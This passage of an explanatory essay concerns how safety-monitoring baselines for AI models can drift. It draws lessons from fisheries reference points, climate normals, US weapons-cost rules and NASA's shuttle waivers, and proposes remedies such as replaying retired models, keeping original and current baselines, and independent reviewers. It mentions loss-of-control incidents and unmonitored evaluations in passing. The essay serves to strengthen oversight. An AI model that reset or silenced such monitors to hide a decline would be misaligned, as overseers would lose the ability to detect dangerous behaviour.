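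Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, partly agree with a blunter view common among security practitioners, that the companies neglected basic precautions. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and want rules for how AI companies are run that would end a "move fast and break things" attitude. If a company never adopted a precaution, it had no standard to drift from. Neglect therefore explains the unmonitored evaluations better than Vaughan's account does, although OpenAI's use of the same monitors elsewhere suggests it had recognized their value.

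Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that the public reacted fiercely to incidents that did relatively little harm. So far, people outside the companies have not become used to such incidents.

If the normalization account is right, the people approving a model should sincerely think it is safe, as most of the booster engineers did until the eve of the Challenger launch, whereas the calculation account implies that they privately think it is dangerous. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now doubt whether the strongest models they have built are safe enough to release. If those employees are typical, years of building stronger models have not made staff less alert to danger. But the report does not establish whether the people who approve releases, or reset the monitors, share those doubts.

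## When should a baseline move, and what stops it from creeping?

A company that never reset its monitoring baseline would eventually be comparing its current model with the behavior of one it had retired. But resetting the baseline after every update can hide a decline. Fisheries managers face a similar choice when ocean conditions change, and they disagree about what to do.

### Should a fishing target follow the sea?

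Managers judge a fish stock against reference points, such as the stock size that would give the largest catch year after year. They usually calculate these from the stock's history, assuming that the fish still breed and grow as well as they did in the past. Warmer water can make that assumption false.

Some fish stocks may be unable to reach their old targets. *Key Literature Related to Dynamic Reference Points* (2026), a research digest from the New England Fishery Management Council, describes a study of three Canadian cod stocks. Without fishing, the stocks could have grown by 20 to 30 percent in good periods, but two of them might have shrunk in bad periods. Yellowtail flounder on Georges Bank, off New England, have stayed scarce since 2010 despite decades of light fishing, and researchers mainly blame warmer water near the seabed. Holding such a stock to its old target could keep a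 fishery closed for years without bringing the fish back.

Moving the reference points can also help fish stocks. The ecologist Jeremy Collie found that more than half of 84 US stocks had become better or worse at producing young, according to NEFMC's *Dynamic Reference Points State of Play* (2026). In simulations, fishing rules that tracked these changes kept stocks near their target size, while fixed rules gave similar average catches but failed to do so in bad periods. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) reports a similar advantage for three stocks, along with larger catches when conditions improved.

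Szuwalski, Hollowed and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets*, explain how lowering a target as the environment worsens can leave fish with less protection. Many managers follow a rule that reduces fishing once a stock falls below its target size. Suppose the sea can support 1,000 tonnes of a species, and the target is half of that. Conditions then worsen until the sea can support only 500 tonnes, and the stock drops to 300. Under the old target of 500 tonnes, the stock is 40 percent too small, so managers cut fishing. If they lower the target to 250 tonnes, the stock is 20 percent above it, so fishing can continue at the full rate.

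Szuwalski and colleagues used projections to compare moving the target with keeping the old one for snow crab in the Bering Sea, which are likely to produce fewer young as the sea ice shrinks. Moving the target gave 19 percent larger catches from 2030 to 2040. From 2050, keeping the old target gave 10 percent larger catches and left 28 percent more crab in the sea. In a simulation of stocks around the world, moving the targets increased the total catch by 3 percent, but keeping the old ones left 8 percent more fish overall. Declining stocks accounted for most of the difference. Moving their targets increased their catch by 10 percent but left the stocks 34 percent smaller.

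Part of the disagreement may be about which number moves. Collie's rules changed how hard people fished as conditions changed. Much of the danger that Szuwalski and colleagues describe comes from lowering the stock size at which people must start fishing less. Methot, Karp and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination*, outline an approach in which managers would base the rebuilding target on current conditions, so that the stock could reach it, but would use a long-term figure to decide when fishing must slow down. They know of no fishery that has tried this.

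### A baseline that moved

Jackass morwong, a fish caught off southeastern Australia, shows how hard it can be to judge a baseline reset even afterwards. Day, Bessell-Browne and Curin Osorio (2021) recount its history in *Eastern Jackass Morwong (Nemadactylus macropterus) stock assessment*. Catches had fallen for decades, but the eastern stock had not recovered. In 2009 scientists considered a model in which the stock had shifted to producing fewer young, but decided they needed more evidence. They accepted the model in 2011.

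The 2010 assessment had put the stock at 26 percent of its size before fishing began. The 2011 assessment put it at 35 percent of a new baseline, calculated for conditions in 1988. Under Australia's rule, the recommended catch starts to shrink when a stock falls below 35 percent, so the stock was now at the threshold instead of well below it. The recommended catch for the eastern stock rose from 228 tonnes to 358.

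Assessments in 2015 and 2018 gave similar results. In 2021, new data put the stock at 15 percent, and the recommended catch fell to zero. *Jackass Morwong (2023)*, by Emery, Liggins and colleagues, classes the eastern stock as depleted. According to AFMA's *SESSF species summaries 2026*, the catch limit for the whole species was 50 tonnes for 2025–26, and the regulator recommended the same limit for the following season.

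Day and colleagues attribute the lower estimate largely to several years of poor breeding and to new data that reduced earlier estimates of young fish. Boats in the east had also caught less than 150 tonnes a year on average since 2015, well below the recommended amount. But Emery and colleagues report that fishing pressure had exceeded its target in 27 of the previous 30 years, so the environment was probably not the only cause. The reset may still have done harm by making a badly reduced stock look as if it needed no extra protection, giving managers less reason to act before 2021.

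### What evidence would justify a reset?

Blaming the environment also changes who is responsible. A 2015 paper by Klaer and colleagues, which NEFMC summarizes, notes that it lets fisheries managers "off the hook" for a small stock. For this reason, Methot and colleagues put the burden of proof on people who say the environment has changed. They list four criteria from recent workshops:

- There is consistent evidence of environmental change.
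- Several stocks have changed, not just one.
- The stock has barely responded to changes in fishing, or researchers can account for the link between the two.
- There is good reason to think that the old conditions will not return before the next major assessment.

Experts disagree about whether managers also need to know what caused the change. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization requires them to. According to NEFMC, participants in a 2024 workshop considered this preferable but not essential, as long as the cause was environmental. The stricter rule suits AI better, because engineers can run experiments on both the old model and the new one, which fisheries managers can't do with past and present oceans.

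People also have to check that the world has changed and not just the measurements. In 2006 scientists estimated the morwong stock at about 15 percent of its unfished size when they used every haul containing at least 1 kg of the fish, but at 35 percent when they used only hauls with at least 30 kg. Klaer and colleagues' method therefore scores how well scientists understand their data and model, as well as the evidence for a change and its cause.

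An AI team can make the same check more directly by running the retired model on the new requests with the current filter. The safety filter flagged 20 replies in 10,000 before an update and 28 after it. If the retired model gets 22 flags in this test, two of the eight extra flags come from changes in the requests or the filter, and six come from the new model. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote each reply can then read a sample to find out whether the new model's replies are worse or only longer. The team has good reason to reset the baseline if the replies are only longer, but it should fix the model if they are worse.

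### Using two baselines

Meteorologists use both an old baseline and a new one. The World Meteorological Organization defines "normal" weather as a 30-year average and updates it every decade, most recently to 1991–2020. It also keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for long-term change. Suppose a town's average July temperature was 20°C in the earlier period and 21°C in the later one. A July at 21.3°C is 0.3 degrees above normal, which is useful to a farmer or a power company, and 1.3 degrees above the fixed reference, a figure that includes the long-term warming.

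This is a remedy for shifting baseline syndrome, and it takes little work as long as someone keeps the measurements comparable when a weather station moves or changes its instruments. But nobody has to act when the gap between the two baselines grows. The fixed baseline also already includes some warming, since the world warmed by roughly a third of a degree between the late nineteenth century and 1961–1990.

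Older records can change what managers do. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, describe how researchers reconstructed snapper catches in eastern Australia from up to 60 years before the existing baseline. Managers then moved the start of their stock model back. In southern Australia, evidence that oyster reefs had once been widespread helped win funding for more than 40 restoration projects. These cases don't show that the fish or reefs recovered as a result.

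Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the US Defense Department must notify Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapon rises too far above either its current or its original baseline. Congress added the original baseline in the defense act for fiscal 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, last updated in 2016. Before then, the department could avoid a breach by "re-baselining" a program. GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, had warned in 2005 that comparing programs only with their latest baseline could obscure how they were doing over time.

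A breach is now "significant" if the cost is at least 15 percent above the current baseline or 30 percent above the original. For a "critical" breach, the thresholds are 25 and 50 percent, respectively. The table shows an imaginary weapon whose cost rises by 13 percent four times, with the current baseline updated after each rise.

| Rise | Unit cost ($ million) | Above current baseline | Above original baseline | Result using the current baseline only | Result using both |
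|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 13% | 13% | No breach | No breach |
| 2 | 128 | 13% | 28% | No breach | No breach |
| 3 | 144 | 13% | 44% | No breach | Significant |
| 4 | 163 | 13% | 63% | No breach | Critical |

The new rule had a gap at first, because the amendment allowed the department to replace a program's original baseline with its current one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reports that the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone were both more than 50 percent over their original baselines, but neither counted as a breach.

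The Congressional Research Service counted 37 breaches after that, from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical. The number fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two a year in 2011–2015, but the service lists several possible reasons, including tighter budgets, better cost estimates and fewer new programs. The count therefore doesn't show whether the original baseline helped control costs.

Unlike the climate normals, the rule also has consequences. Since 2009, the department has had to cancel a program after a critical breach unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. But if the program survives, the department may revise the program's original baseline, and the test then no longer counts the earlier cost growth.

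A fixed baseline can raise false alarms too. The department once cut its order for one type of small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600. The cost of making each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the development costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17 percent. This counted as a significant breach even though nobody had managed the program badly. Congress later relaxed one of the penalties for critical breaches caused mainly by a change in order size.

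### Someone who can say no

A second baseline does little to stop normalization of deviance if the people who want to proceed also decide what counts as a problem. NASA's staff knew about the no-debris rule before Columbia's last flight, but no one outside the shuttle program had the power to enforce it.

NASA had supposedly dealt with this after Challenger by creating a safety office at headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the head of this office had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that this work still depended on other programs for money. Government auditors had pointed out in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

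The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, so the shuttle program would not have made the STS-112 foam decision. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted NASA to report to Congress every year on its progress, because the Board expected the vigilance that followed the accident to "inevitably dissipate over time".

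NASA set up an authority of this kind in 2005 under its chief engineer. In 2006 it moved much of the responsibility to engineering managers at its field centres, who were outside the shuttle program's chain of command but closer to the work. NASA still has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health.

The arrangement was tested in June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight after the accident. Bryan O'Connor, who was still NASA's head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, went on record against launching until NASA had redesigned some of the remaining foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to fly anyway. O'Connor and Scolese did not fight the decision, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the orbiter. The shuttle returned safely.

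This was an improvement on 2003 because the objections reached the person in charge, who had to overrule them openly. In that sense, an independent authority also counters structural secrecy. But the two officials could not stop the launch, so they had less power than the task force's third key would have given them.

The shuttle's later record doesn't show whether the reform worked. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of doing so.

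Independent reviewers need their own staff, money and technical knowledge, and they can delay work that turns out to be safe. They may also be too cautious, because people will blame them for an accident but rarely for a delay. Giving the final decision to someone more senior, as NASA did, limits that problem but weakens their power to refuse.

### Permissions that run out

More than a third of NASA's waivers for critical shuttle parts had gone ten years without review. Expiry dates would have forced someone to look at them again. An expiry date addresses normalization of deviance because a past acceptance stops counting as permission once it lapses.

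Airlines already work this way. A US airline may fly a plane with certain equipment broken, but many of these permissions come with a repair deadline of 3, 10 or 120 days. The airline can extend some deadlines, but it can't ignore one because the fault has become familiar.

Expiry dates are not enough if waivers are easy to renew. Lawrence Mulloy's waivers of the O-ring launch constraint each covered a single launch, but he kept issuing new ones. Renewal has to be harder than the first approval, for example by requiring new test results or a more senior signature. Short deadlines make more sense for a small number of dangerous exceptions, because reviews take time. If each of the shuttle's 3,233 waivers had expired after two years, NASA would have had to review about six every working day, and the reviews would soon have become a formality.

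Written reasons have a similar weakness. Thiokol gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem before it had found a fix. A useful rule would be to count only reasons that would still hold if nobody had accepted a similar result before.

It also helps to write the criteria before seeing the results, as manufacturers do in the FDA's change control plans. A team that decides in June how large a rise it will accept can't adjust the limit in July to fit the new model. This takes little effort. But a team can't foresee every good reason for a reset, so it will need a way to make exceptions.

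### What AI monitoring would need

These remedies all come from fields where the thing being measured changes more slowly than an AI model. The table shows what each would require of a company that updates its models often.

| Remedy | What an AI company would need | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before a reset | Working copies of old models and a way to run them on new requests | Computing time, and a delay before the new alarm is ready |
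| Original and current baselines | A limit on total change since launch, as well as on change since the last update | False alarms when users or the product have changed for good reasons |
| An independent authority | A reviewer whose budget and manager do not depend on the release date | Slower updates, and a need for scarce experts |
| Expiring permissions | Loosened alarm limits that return to their old values unless someone renews them | Sudden alarms if a sound reset lapses by mistake |
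| Written reasons | A record of who changed each baseline, what they tested and what they found | Routine paperwork that nobody reads |

The baseline can move from the first model's score if later models improve. Testing each new model against all earlier approved models protects those gains too.

To store a model, a team needs to keep its weights (the numbers that training produces), the instructions it ran with, the tools it could use, the safety filter, and software that can still run them all. A business that rents a model from another company may have none of this, because the supplier can retire the old version. Saved replies can't replace the model itself, so the business would have to run the old and new versions side by side before the old one is withdrawn, or ask for continued access in its contract.

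Tests also have to be large enough to give repeatable results. In the safety-filter example, the old and new models differed by six flags in 10,000 requests, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 requests to each model, the expected difference would be 60 flags, with a standard error of about 22, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Long conversations are harder to replay, because the user would have responded differently to a different reply. Old requests can also contain private information that the company isn't allowed to keep.

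Few companies could have an independent reviewer check every monitoring decision, and most resets don't need one. For example, an engineer could adjust a brightness limit on a factory camera alone after rerunning the standard tests. The reviewer's consent would matter more when a reset silences an alarm about dangerous behaviour, when the total change since launch exceeds its limit, or when the team can no longer run the old model. In those cases the old alarm should stay on until the reviewer agrees, even if the new model is already in use, because otherwise delaying the review would have the same effect as approving the reset.
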